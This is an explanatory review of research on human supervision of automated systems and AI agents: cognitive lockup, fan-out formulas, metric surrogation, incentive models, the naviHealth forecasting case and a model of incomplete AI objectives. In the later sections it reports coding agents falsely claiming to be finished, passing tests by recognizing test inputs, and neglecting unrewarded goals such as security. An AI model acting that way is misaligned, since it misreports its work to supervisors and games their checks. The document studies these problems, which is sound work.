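| Operator's choice | Switch to the boiler | Stay with the pump |

The boiler is equally dangerous in both cases, but the hurried operator leaves it alone at first. The boiler's priority rises while it is unattended. If it rises by one point a second, the operator will turn to the boiler after four or five seconds. The same mechanism delayed the simulated pilot who was watching the storm.

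The number of goals has at least as much influence as the deadline. In this example, a third active goal would add 10 to the switching cost, slightly more than the 9 that time pressure adds. The operator would then stay with the pump even with three minutes to reset it. Oddly, the switching cost also keeps rising once the time required exceeds the time available, when the operator can no longer finish by the deadline. People may well behave like this, but this is often when they have the most reason to give up on the task.

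Mioch and colleagues took most of their parameter values from the literature and were still testing them when they published the model. They left out complexity because of Meij's result. They also left out how close a task is to completion, the factor that turned out to matter in Schreuder and Mioch's experiment.

### Overload or reluctance to stop

Researchers have also blamed cognitive lockup on poor awareness of the system. Kerstholt and Passenier suggested that automation can leave operators without a good understanding of how the subsystems are linked. Meij's participants had seen the second fire, so in that task they had not simply failed to look. But an operator can see a fault and still not anticipate how fast it will spread. Schreuder and Mioch found that people improved on their second attempt, perhaps because they had by then seen what happened to an urgent fire they left waiting.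 The participants may equally have learned a rule for scoring more points.

The evidence on overload is mixed, and overload can evidently make people switch tasks too often as well as stay on one too long. Besides Meij's result on complexity, Schreuder and Mioch cite a 2006 study by Grootjen, Neerincx and Veltman in which people handled emergencies on a ship. Under the heaviest load, participants switched between tasks much more than the best strategy required.

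Looije and Mioch (2011), in *The effect of task load on the occurrence of cognitive lockup*, put 16 pilots in a high-fidelity flight simulator and varied the time pressure, the number of tasks and how nearly complete the current task was. They measured how long the pilots took to start a new, high-priority task, and asked them how much effort the work had required. In this study, by contrast, time pressure, the number of tasks and the effort they demanded appeared to make lockup more likely. Looije and Mioch concluded that a high task load might explain part of it.

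This result agrees with the switching-cost model but not with the fire experiment, which came from the same Dutch research institute in the same year. Jipp, Möhlenbrink and colleagues (2011), in *Does Cognitive Lockup Depend on the Situation, on the Person*, also found an effect of time pressure in a cockpit simulator. Their pilots handled an autopilot failure and then a change of runway, and showed more lockup when these events came later in the approach and left less time to prepare. But the study measured lockup by how far the aircraft strayed from its route, and a hurried pilot might fly less accurately for other reasons.

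Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. The people fighting fires had at most two problems and a fixed deadline, and Schreuder and Mioch limit their conclusion about time pressure to such deadlines. A pilot on approach has much more to keep track of. Pilots also learn an explicit order of priorities, from flying the aircraft first to managing its systems last, which may make them less inclined to stay with an almost finished task. Iani and Wickens cite a dissertation by Colvin (2000) in which pilots said that the degree of completion affected which task they chose, but their actual behavior depended on it only a little and much more on the task's importance.

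The simulator results are therefore better evidence about cockpits than the fire experiment. But 16 pilots is a small group, and a late start is ambiguous because a busy pilot may have had no free moment or may have decided to finish something first.

Limited capacity and a bias toward finishing could also be parts of the same explanation. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025) reviews evidence that people become attached to a goal simply by choosing it. In one of the studies, adults and children chose between two goals and learned what each would require either before or after choosing. Those who learned this afterward tended to stick with their choice, although they had not yet invested anything in it. Holton and colleagues argue that this stubbornness can be useful because reconsidering a goal and switching to another both take mental effort, which is limited.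 A supervisor who kept reconsidering what to work on would get little done.

The saving seems to come partly from taking in less information. In another experiment that Holton and colleagues describe, people worked toward a goal while receiving updates on the value of that goal and its alternatives. As they progressed, they increasingly ignored updates about the alternatives, but they still responded when their own goal lost value. These were laboratory games with small rewards, and nobody was supervising a machine. If the same thing happens in a control room, cognitive lockup could turn into tunneling. An operator might knowingly leave a second fault for later, then fail to notice it getting worse as the first repair nears completion.

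## Dividing attention among many agents

The operators in those experiments supervised one ship or one cockpit. Many supervisors now run several agents at once, each working on its own task and likely to need help at an unpredictable moment. How many agents one person can manage depends on how long each agent can work without attention and how much attention it then needs. In the early 2000s, roboticists worked out how to calculate this number for people directing small teams of robots.

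### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define neglect time and interaction time. When a user looks away from a robot, it keeps making progress at first, but its effectiveness falls once it finishes its instructions or runs into a rock. Neglect time is how long its effectiveness takes to fall below the lowest level the user will accept. Interaction time is how long the user must then spend getting the robot to work properly again, including working out what has gone wrong.

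Each robot therefore takes up a fixed share of the user's time, which is the interaction time divided by the sum of the two times. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle, is the reciprocal of that share:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose an AI agent works acceptably for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of its supervisor's time. During those 20 minutes, the supervisor can spend 4 minutes on each of five other agents, so one supervisor can handle 20/4 + 1 = 6 agents.

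This schedule works only if the agents need help at perfectly even intervals, and it leaves the supervisor no spare time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) and the research behind the switching-cost model both put the onset of overload at about 70% of a person's time. In this example, four agents would keep the supervisor busy 67% of the time, and a fifth would raise that to 83%.

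### Waiting for a supervisor who has not noticed

Cummings and Mitchell also point out that agents often have to wait. The supervisor may be busy with another agent, or may not have noticed that this one needs help. They add both kinds of waiting to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each interaction in the example comes with 4 minutes of waiting, fan-out falls from 6 to 20/(4 + 4) + 1 = 3.5.

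The lower figure is best read as including a penalty for delay. An agent waiting in a queue does not take up the supervisor's time, because the supervisor is busy with another agent. A supervisor who did not mind the delays could serve seven of these agents, since each would need 4 minutes in every 28. Cummings and Mitchell offer their version as a cautious upper limit for work where delay is dangerous, and say it does not predict exactly how many vehicles a person could control.

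An experiment with 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, measured how long aircraft waited for an operator's attention. Each person supervised four simulated unmanned aircraft on a mission to destroy targets on a schedule. The aircraft flew themselves, and the operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Waits that the operators did not notice averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in a queue. In some cases an operator forgot to arm and fire, and left an aircraft circling over its target. In others an aircraft flew into a threat area and the operator did not redirect it.

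Each operator used one of four planning displays. One of these highlighted future periods when several aircraft would need attention at once and suggested moving a target to another time. Operators with this display fixated on it. Whenever they had no specific task, they tried to smooth out the schedule, although removing one conflict sometimes created another. Meanwhile, they lost track of what the aircraft were doing. Long queues formed late in the session, when several difficult changes arrived together. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these operators were not effectively controlling even the four aircraft they had.

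With another display, the automation armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Even with that display, the estimated fan-out fell by 36% when waiting time was included. The largest drop among the four displays was 67%.

Only three people used each display, so the differences between displays are uncertain. Cummings and Mitchell also had to infer from mouse activity what the operators had noticed. An operator who thought hard about one aircraft without using the mouse would have looked the same as one who had noticed nothing.

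### Testing the formula

In *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007), twelve people directed teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots, which fetched objects from a maze in eight-minute sessions. To pick up an object, the person had to find a city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for identifying something in a robot's video. The person gained a point for each object fetched and lost one for each robot still in the maze at the end.

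People collected just under eight objects with two robots, more with four, and still more with six, but no more with eight than with six. They also lost more robots as the team grew, with a clear jump between four and six. Crandall and Cummings put the best team size at four to six robots. The table shows the average times they measured and the fan-out each formula gives for those times.

| Robots | Interaction (s) | Neglect (s) | Waiting (s) | Original formula | Formula with waiting |
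|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 18.2 | 22.3 | 8.7 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 16.9 | 36.6 | 26.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 15.8 | 44.7 | 45.0 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 15.7 | 52.2 | 67.6 | 4.3 | 1.6 |

(The paper's text gives 2.45 for the original formula with two robots, but its own times give 2.2.)

Neither formula predicts the limit well. The original one gives a different answer for each team size, and someone who had tested only pairs of robots would have concluded that two was about the limit. The formula that includes waiting gives more consistent answers, but they are much too low. It puts the limit below two, when people did best with at least four.

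The original formula fails here because neglect time depends on the person as well as the robot. The robots stayed the same, yet their measured neglect time more than doubled as the teams grew. With only two robots, people had time to step in before a robot had finished what it was doing. Olsen and Wood (2004) had met the same difficulty in *Fan-out*. They first timed how long simulated robots could run alone, and the times were much longer than in actual use. Their videotapes showed users redirecting robots that were heading for a dead end, and setting short goals because they did not trust the robots with longer ones. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits neglect time into how long a robot can operate by itself and how long the person thinks it can. The person's estimate may be too high as well as too low, and a supervisor who overestimates an agent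 will take on more agents and return to each too late.

Interaction time also varies. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to attend to, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two should take longer as the number of robots grows. One of their experiments gave some support for this, because estimated effort per interaction fell by more than a quarter as the number of robots people kept active dropped from about four to fewer than two. But people in the maze experiment spent slightly less time per visit when they had more robots, perhaps because they were hurrying.

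### People running several AI agents

Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers for *ParallelPilot*, all of whom regularly run several AI coding agents at once. Most ran two to four agents, typically three. They usually started a second agent to fill the time while the first was working. All 14 found the supervision a burden. One participant focused on the details in one window and then could not remember, or even find, what they had told the agent in another. Participants watched for finished work, errors, unusual delays and requests for clarification. Errors and requests needed an immediate response, but participants missed them most often. They sometimes discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer all along.

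The researchers then built a tool that plans which tasks can run in parallel, records each agent's work, and shows all the agents on one dashboard, where an agent's card blinks when that agent needs attention. Sixteen people, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, each did one set of six small programming tasks with the tool and a similar set without it, with 20 minutes per set. The ratings in the table are the participants' own, on a scale from 1 to 7.

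| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---:|---:|
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tasks completed, of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Felt they were switching instead of progressing | 3.81 | 2.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed them | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control (difference not significant) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Their interventions redirected the agent (not significant) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

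With the tool, participants noticed much more reliably when an agent needed them, but felt little better at fixing the problem. Some thought the tool had taken away work that used to keep them informed. Two said that checking each session by hand had reinforced their memory of what the agents were doing. Another noticed that they tended to keep moving forward and ask fewer follow-up questions.

*When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,488 US workers about mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond their capacity. Fourteen percent of AI users had experienced it, and those most at risk used several tools or oversaw several agents, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). In software engineering the figure was 18%, ITPro reports. Workers with this fatigue had 33% more decision fatigue and made 39%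 more major errors than other workers, according to UNLEASH (2026). The survey cannot show that the agents caused the errors, since people in demanding jobs may use more agents and also make more mistakes.

People can find agents useful even when supervising them is tiring. In another survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), half of the 203 developers said both that agents reduced their workload and that at least five supervision activities were very or extremely demanding.

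### Where the formula fits and where it fails

The formula fits the part of this work that involves keeping agents busy. An agent that has stopped to ask a question is in much the same position as a robot that has reached its goal. When the new tool made such stops easier to notice, people ran about one more agent at a time, which is consistent with the formula that includes waiting. However, the tool also planned the tasks, so the dashboard may not account for the whole increase.

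It is harder to notice that an agent needs help when it does not stop. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports that people spent only about 14 to 24 seconds intervening in an agent's work on the web. An interaction time that short makes the fan-out look very large, but these agents could not recognize that they needed help and ask for it, so somebody had to keep watching them. Olsen and Goodrich describe an earlier version of this problem, in which a robot looks effective because it is racing toward its target, but is making negative progress because it is heading into a dead end. A coding agent can similarly look effective by claiming to be done when parts of the work are missing or broken, which 41% of developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* said they often encountered. The neglect time of such an agent ended before it reported that it was done, and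 the supervisor cannot tell when.

A supervisor also has to review finished work, which takes longer the more the agent has done. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. Even with the slowest agent and the fastest reader, 20 minutes of writing would take 70 minutes to read, giving a fan-out of 20/70 + 1, or about 1.3. Agents also plan and run tests, so their average output is lower. At a tenth of that speed, the fan-out would be about 3.9. Longer runs would not raise either figure, because reading time grows in proportion. Someone who supervises ten such agents must be leaving a lot of code unread.

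The formula also assumes that the agents are independent. Robots in separate parts of a maze are nearly independent, but two coding agents may edit the same file. One developer told Long and colleagues that reconciling overlapping work had taken longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.

### When fan-out becomes the target

Fan-out measures how many agents a person handles, but not what the agents achieve. Olsen and Goodrich warned that a designer could increase a robot's neglect time just by slowing it down, since a slow robot takes longer to get into trouble. Olsen and Wood ran one type of robot at five speeds, with people directing as many robots as they could. People kept an average of 4.44 robots active at the lowest speed and only 1.62 at the highest, which was five times as fast. The lowest speed therefore had the highest fan-out, but if we multiply the number of active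 robots by their speed, the fastest robots covered about 80% more ground than the slowest. Ground covered is only a rough measure of a search.

With AI agents, the easiest way to increase fan-out is to check less. If the supervisor in the first example cut each 4-minute interaction to 1 minute, fan-out would rise from 6 to 21, even if the supervisor had been using the other 3 minutes to catch mistakes. The experiment with the new tool does not show how much such checking matters, because participants did not have to review any code and the researchers counted a task as complete after a light check that the code contained the change. The 63% gain in tasks per minute therefore measures tasks completed before review.

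Employers may encourage supervisors to maximize measures of AI activity. Bedard and colleagues report in Harvard Business Review that some firms reward employees for token consumption, the amount of text their AI tools process, as a proxy for performance. Meta counts lines of AI-generated code when assessing its engineers. A supervisor can raise either figure by starting another agent, even without time to check its work.

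## How a measure takes the place of the goal

An engineer whose employer counts lines of AI-generated code may know that the line count is not the goal, but other people lose sight of the difference. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) named this "surrogation" in *Lost in Translation*, and accounting researchers have since studied it in experiments on managers or people playing the part of managers.

The usual example is a company that wants satisfied customers and surveys them. The score misses customers who don't reply and problems the survey doesn't ask about. If complaints rise along with the score, a manager who remembers this will treat the score as evidence and want to know why complaints are rising, while a manager who surrogates will count the score as success and explain the complaints away. Both use the same score, so an observer can tell them apart only when it diverges from customers'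 real satisfaction.

### Why the number is easier to think with

Choi and colleagues explain surrogation by attribute substitution, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick described in 2002. When a question is hard, people often answer an easier, similar one without noticing the switch. It is easier to see whether the score went up than to judge whether thousands of customers are satisfied. A developer makes the same switch by asking whether the tests passed instead of whether the code is correct.

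*An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* reports an experiment that looked for signs of this in people's brain activity as they processed phrases about measures and phrases about strategy. Regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones were also more active for the measures, while regions that respond more to abstract words were more active for the strategies. People therefore seem to process measures somewhat like concrete words. Greater brain activity and slower responses were also associated with less surrogation. The researchers take this as support for the view that thinking harder reduces surrogation, but it is only a correlation, and the slower people may have been more careful to begin with.

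### With and without a bonus

In two experiments, Choi and colleagues found that managers paid on one measure of a strategic aim were more prone to surrogation, or treating the measure as the aim itself, than managers paid on several measures of the same aim. Attribute substitution would predict this, because a single number can easily replace the aim in a manager's mind. Several numbers will sometimes disagree, which forces the manager to think about what they were meant to measure.

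Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, compared pay for performance with fixed pay. Eighty online workers read a short business case about a company whose culture stressed either control or flexibility, and made decisions as if they were managers. Everyone received $2.50 for taking part and could earn up to $9, depending on their group and their decisions. The people paid for performance surrogated significantly more. Culture made no detectable difference, but with only about 20 people in each combination of pay and culture, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

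Akinyele had a different explanation, based on inattentional blindness. On this view, a manager who concentrates on a metric fails to notice other information, much as the radiologists failed to notice the gorilla. The effect of pay fits this explanation and attribute substitution equally well.

It also fits a third explanation, self-interest. Akinyele's own example of surrogation is professors who raise grades late in the semester to get better student evaluations. But those professors probably know the difference between good evaluations and good teaching.

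In an experiment described in *Surrogation*, people treated the measure as the goal even when nobody paid them on it. Earlier research had found that pay makes this substitution, called surrogation, worse. The experiment also supported the idea that keeping the measure and the goal separate takes more mental effort than merging them. An employer who abolishes a bonus but keeps the measure would therefore remove only one cause of metric fixation.

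### What reduces surrogation

Using several measures is the easiest remedy to adopt. To meet sales targets, Wells Fargo employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank now uses a range of customer measures instead of emphasizing one, according to NC State's *Preventing Metrics from Replacing Your Strategy*. The 2012 experiments support this remedy, but they show only that several measures are better than one. Several measures can also miss the same problem. If a developer writes five sets of tests from the same specification, all five will miss whatever the specification left out.

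The same three researchers tested another remedy in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013). Managers who took part in choosing the strategy surrogated less. Deliberating about the strategy without choosing it made no detectable difference, which surprised the researchers. They concluded that making the choice appeared both necessary and sufficient to reduce surrogation. "Necessary" seems too strong, since they had already reduced surrogation by paying people on several measures.

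The managers in the experiment chose the strategy, although Akinyele describes the lesson as letting managers choose the measures. The nearest equivalent for someone supervising an AI agent would be deciding what the work should achieve. Choosing which tests the agent must pass is a different decision and might even strengthen the supervisor's trust in the tests.

*Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) examines flexible measurement systems, which can be adjusted as conditions change. In an experiment on investment in new products, flexibility significantly reduced surrogation when the business environment was changing quickly and when the decisions had opportunity costs, meaning that money spent on one option was no longer available for another. Flexibility may matter less in a stable business, where last year's measure may still be a good one, or when a manager can fund everything and so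 has less reason to ask which project serves the strategy best. But flexibility also lets a supervisor adjust a measure to make poor work look good.

None of these remedies requires people to stop measuring. The historian Jerry Muller, who criticizes "metric fixation" in *The Tyranny of Metrics*, objects only to excessive and inappropriate measurement. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* replies to such critics that the best strategies increasingly have the best metrics. Better metrics would help, but they don't remove the danger, because people get little practice in doubting a measure that is nearly always right.

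### The water level at Three Mile Island

The operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had such a measure. Water under high pressure carried heat away from the reactor core. A tank connected to the cooling system, called the pressurizer, kept the pressure steady with a cushion of steam above its water. The operators could read the water level in the pressurizer, but no instrument directly showed how much water covered the core. Normally this did not matter, because water in the pressurizer meant that the rest of the system was full.

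At about four in the morning on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer opened as designed, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed again within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light on the control panel showed only whether the control system was sending the valve a signal to open. When the light went out, the operators took it to mean that the valve was closed.

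According to *The Need for Change* (1979), the presidential commission's report on the accident, the pressure had fallen so far after about two minutes that two emergency pumps started automatically and began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. At such low pressure, water elsewhere in the system was boiling, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, where the level kept rising. The operators concluded that there was too much water. They had been trained not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without its steam cushion they would lose control of the pressure. So they turned off one emergency pump and cut the other back to less than 100 gallons a minute. The top of the core was later left without water, and roughly half of the core melted.

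The pressure reading conflicted with this interpretation. The commission thought the operators should have recognized a leak from the falling pressure and steady coolant temperature. It concluded that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if they had left the emergency pumps on. It also blamed the operators' training, the confusing procedures and the design of the control room. Eighteen months earlier, operators at a similar plant in Ohio had cut back the emergency water for the same reason. They did no damage because their reactor was running at low power, but nobody passed the lesson on to Three Mile Island.

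The operators cared about the core and took the level as evidence about it, but they did not know when that evidence stopped being reliable. This differs somewhat from surrogation, in which they would have stopped thinking about the core. In both cases, people act on a number that no longer tracks the goal, and they cannot tell this from the number alone. The accident also shows a limit to using several measures, since the operators had a second measure that disagreed with the first but had not learned what the disagreement meant.

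### Rewarding the part of supervision that employers can count

An employer can count the cases a supervisor closes, but usually can't see how carefully the supervisor checked them. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered a worker whose tasks compete for the same time and energy, and whose employer can measure only some of those tasks. Rewarding a measured task makes the worker do more of it, which makes further effort on the other tasks harder. The worker then does less of the unmeasured tasks, even though the employer hasn't discouraged them.

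A small example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a supervisor can put effort into closing cases, which the employer counts, and into checking them, which it does not. Each unit of either gives the supervisor 6 points of professional satisfaction, and each unit of closing also earns a bonus. The more of a task the supervisor has done, the more tiring the next unit becomes, and effort on the other task adds half as much to the fatigue. The supervisor increases each kind of effort until the next unit is exactly as tiring as it is rewarding:

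closing + ½ × checking = 6 + bonus

checking + ½ × closing = 6

Solving the two equations gives these results:

| Bonus per unit of closing | Effort on closing | Effort on checking |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 |

With a bonus of 3, the number of closed cases doubles and checking falls by half, but the employer sees only the first change. The supervisor also works harder in total, so even someone watching how busy they were might be pleased. Nobody in the example is confused about what matters, so asking the supervisor to think harder about the overall goal, which might help with surrogation, would not change the calculation.

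Holmström and Milgrom showed that when the unmeasured work is important enough, the best contract may include no bonus, even if the employer can measure the other task perfectly. This depends on people being willing to do some of the work without a bonus, like the supervisor who takes satisfaction in checking. Another solution is to divide the jobs, so that one person earns a bonus for the work that is easy to measure and another does the rest for a fixed salary. The problem also disappears if doing one task makes the other easier enough. If checking a case made it much quicker to close, a bonus for closing would encourage checking too.

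Customer ratings may have the same effect on service workers. Syracuse University's *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (2026) describes research on whether ratings lead employees to favor visible friendliness over technical quality, which customers find harder to judge. A car owner can tell at once whether a mechanic was pleasant, but may not learn for months whether the brakes were fixed properly.

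### Paying people to check work that is almost always right

An employer could try to reward checking indirectly, by paying people when the final work is correct. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon modeled why this becomes harder as AI improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarizes their argument. As errors become rarer, a person has to review more correct work to find each one, and the pay needed to keep them checking rises sharply.

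A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose it takes $2 worth of effort to check an item, and a check catches any error. The employer can't see whether the worker checked, so it pays a bonus for every item that turns out to be correct. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the worker's chance of earning the bonus by 10 percentage points. The bonus must then be at least $20 to make the effort worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the bonus must be $200, because a worker who approves everything unread will collect it on 99% of items anyway. In general:

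bonus needed = cost of checking / error rate

The employer has to pay this on every item, and saves only the average cost of the errors:

saving per item = error rate × cost of an error

| AI's error rate | Bonus needed per item | Error cost at which checking is worth $2 | Error cost at which the employer would pay the bonus |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | $20 | $20 | $200 |
| 1% | $200 | $200 | $20,000 |
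| 0.1% | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000,000 |

Suppose an AI is wrong 1% of the time, each error costs $5,000, and checking an item takes $2 of effort. Checking saves $50 per item on average, so it is worth doing. But the employer would have to pay $200 to be sure that it happened, and is better off accepting the errors. According to Wharton's summary, organizations in this position may also delay adopting the better AI, or prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

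The result depends on how the employer pays. A $200 fine for each missed error would motivate the worker just as well and cost the employer far less, but few people would accept a job in which one miss could cancel the pay for a hundred checks. Paying $200 only for errors found would also average $2 an item, but the employer would need a reliable way to confirm the errors, and an honest checker might go a long time without earning anything. The calculation also ignores professional pride and fear of blame, which make people check more than the bonus alone would justify. But according to Wharton's summary, professional norms are not enough when the AI rarely fails.

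The most promising remedy in the summary is AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose all the errors of the system with a 1% error rate fell in a known tenth of its work. The error rate there would be 10%, so a $20 bonus on those items would be enough, and workers could skip checking the rest. The average cost per item would fall from $200 to $2.

### Staff held to an algorithm's forecast

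Employers can also measure supervisors by how closely they agree with the system they are supposed to check. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, manages nursing-home stays for Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US health insurance program for older and disabled people. Its software, nH Predict, estimates how long each patient will stay by matching them with similar people in a database of six million, using details such as diagnosis, age and living situation (Association of Health Care Journalists, *STAT's Denied by AI series a model of solid investigative journalism*, 2024). The software only makes a forecast, so it is not an agent in the full sense, but the staff who use it are in much the same position as a supervisor because they have to recognize when the forecast does not suit the patient.

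In 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth had set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the length nH Predict projected. Employees were pressured to follow the forecasts almost exactly or lose their jobs, according to *Denied by AI*, STAT's entry for the Online Journalism Awards.

A 1% margin leaves little room for judgment. If the software forecasts an average of 17 days for 100 patients, or 1,700 days in total, the staff can exceed the total by only 17 days. One patient who needs an extra five weeks would use up about twice that, and other patients would have to leave early to make up for it. Even an excellent forecast of the average will be wrong for many individuals. A target like this also makes the forecast harder to correct, because sending people home on the predicted day makes the prediction look accurate.

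Ross and Herman also described Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder who lived alone and was covered by another insurer, Security Health Plan. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* entry for the series says that the algorithm predicted she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days, and that the insurer stopped paying on the 17th day.

Some employees told STAT that the technology was overriding their judgment when patients obviously still needed care. These employees had not surrogated, or mistaken the measure for the goal, because they could see that the forecast didn't match the patient's needs. But the target gave them a reason to follow the forecast anyway.

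UnitedHealth denies that the software decides anything. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve coverage but only physicians can refuse it, and that physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. The company says coordinators use the software to help set the dates on which they review a stay, and then either approve more time or refer the case to a physician. So the forecast could still influence when a stay is questioned, even if no physician ever looks at the forecast.

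Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of physicians to refuse care. The 90% error rate that news reports often attribute to the algorithm is the share of appealed denials that were overturned, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a HEALTH CARE un-covered newsletter article critical of insurers. Only about 0.2% of patients appealed, according to the complaint, and those with strong cases were probably more likely to do so. The true error rate could be much lower, but it can't be determined from the appeals.

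In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed two contract claims to continue. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) requires the company to hand over documents about how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators from November 2017 onward. These may show how naviHealth enforced its target. The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. naviHealth's other practices may have contributed as much to that increase as the software did.

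As of late September 2026, the court had not decided whether the case could proceed as a class action or whether UnitedHealth had broken its contracts. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set December 2027 as the date by which the case should be ready for trial. In its September *Scheduling Order* (2026), the court gave the plaintiffs' experts more time and asked both sides to propose new dates for other deadlines.

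## What happens when an agent is optimized for what its supervisor checks

The naviHealth staff could tell when their target was wrong for a patient because they also knew the patient. An AI agent may have little information besides its target. Developers train agents by rewarding high scores on some measure, and users often tell a coding agent to keep working until the tests pass. The measure then guides the work as well as describing it, and a measure that was adequate for monitoring can fail when an agent optimizes for it.

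Suppose a company has found over the years that code which passes its tests rarely causes trouble. Its programmers were trying to solve customers' problems, and their code passed mostly because it did so. Code can also pass in other ways, such as by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected answers, but the programmers had no reason to write code like that, so the company's records contain no examples of it. An agent rewarded for passing will tend toward whatever way of passing is easiest to find, and the company can't use its past experience to predict how well the resulting code will work. A measure becomes less reliable once somebody aims at it, which researchers call Goodhart's law.

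An agent can also do damage without exploiting a loophole, by neglecting whatever doesn't count toward its score. Similarly, a supervisor who gets a bonus for closing cases puts less effort into checking them.

### A model of an incomplete objective

In their 2020 conference paper *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out when this second kind of damage is certain to occur. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the agent's reward depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so the agent cannot keep increasing one attribute without eventually reducing another. It raises its reward step by step and ends up as close to the maximum as the limits allow. The attributes left out of the reward have no effect on what it does.

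The simplest case has two attributes, a and b, which share 10 units of some resource. For a coding agent, a might be effort on features that the tests cover and b effort on security, which they don't cover. The overall value is:

value = ln a + ln b, where a + b = 10

Because of the logarithms, each extra unit of an attribute adds less value than the one before, and total value falls without limit as either attribute approaches zero. The supervisor watches only a, and the agent maximizes it.

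| a (watched) | b (not watched) | Value |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 7 | 3.04 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.04 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

Up to a = 5, the value rises with a, the number the supervisor watches, so a supervisor who had seen only this range would have good reason to trust a. Past 5, a keeps rising as before, but each increase lowers the value. At a = 9.9, the value is far below where it started. From then on, the agent can keep cutting b to a tenth of what is left indefinitely, and each cut raises a by less than 1% and lowers the value by another 2.30.

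Even a supervisor who has not surrogated, and knows that a is only part of the goal, will get the same result if they let the agent optimize a and don't intervene.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the value must eventually fall below any given level, whichever attributes the reward includes, if two conditions hold. First, going too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. In mathematical terms, for every level of value u, the set of possible states worth at least u must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Second, at least one attribute missing from the reward must be able to fall low enough. (To put the example in exactly the paper's form, we would call ln a and ln b the attributes, since these can fall without limit.)

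We can see what the conditions do by removing them one at a time. If the value were a + b, the two attributes would be perfect substitutes, and the agent could move everything from b to a without harm because the value would stay at 10. If we keep the logarithms but b cannot fall below 1, the agent has to stop at a = 9, where the value is 2.20, the same as at the start. With a minimum of 2 for b, the value would end at 2.77, so the agent would have done some good despite its incomplete reward.

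The paper also applies the model to a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but rewards only the first two, which are easier to measure. The system improves the overall outcome at first, but the improvement levels off and then reverses as the system takes resources away from diversity and well-being. The same thing eventually happens whichever two attributes the designer rewards.

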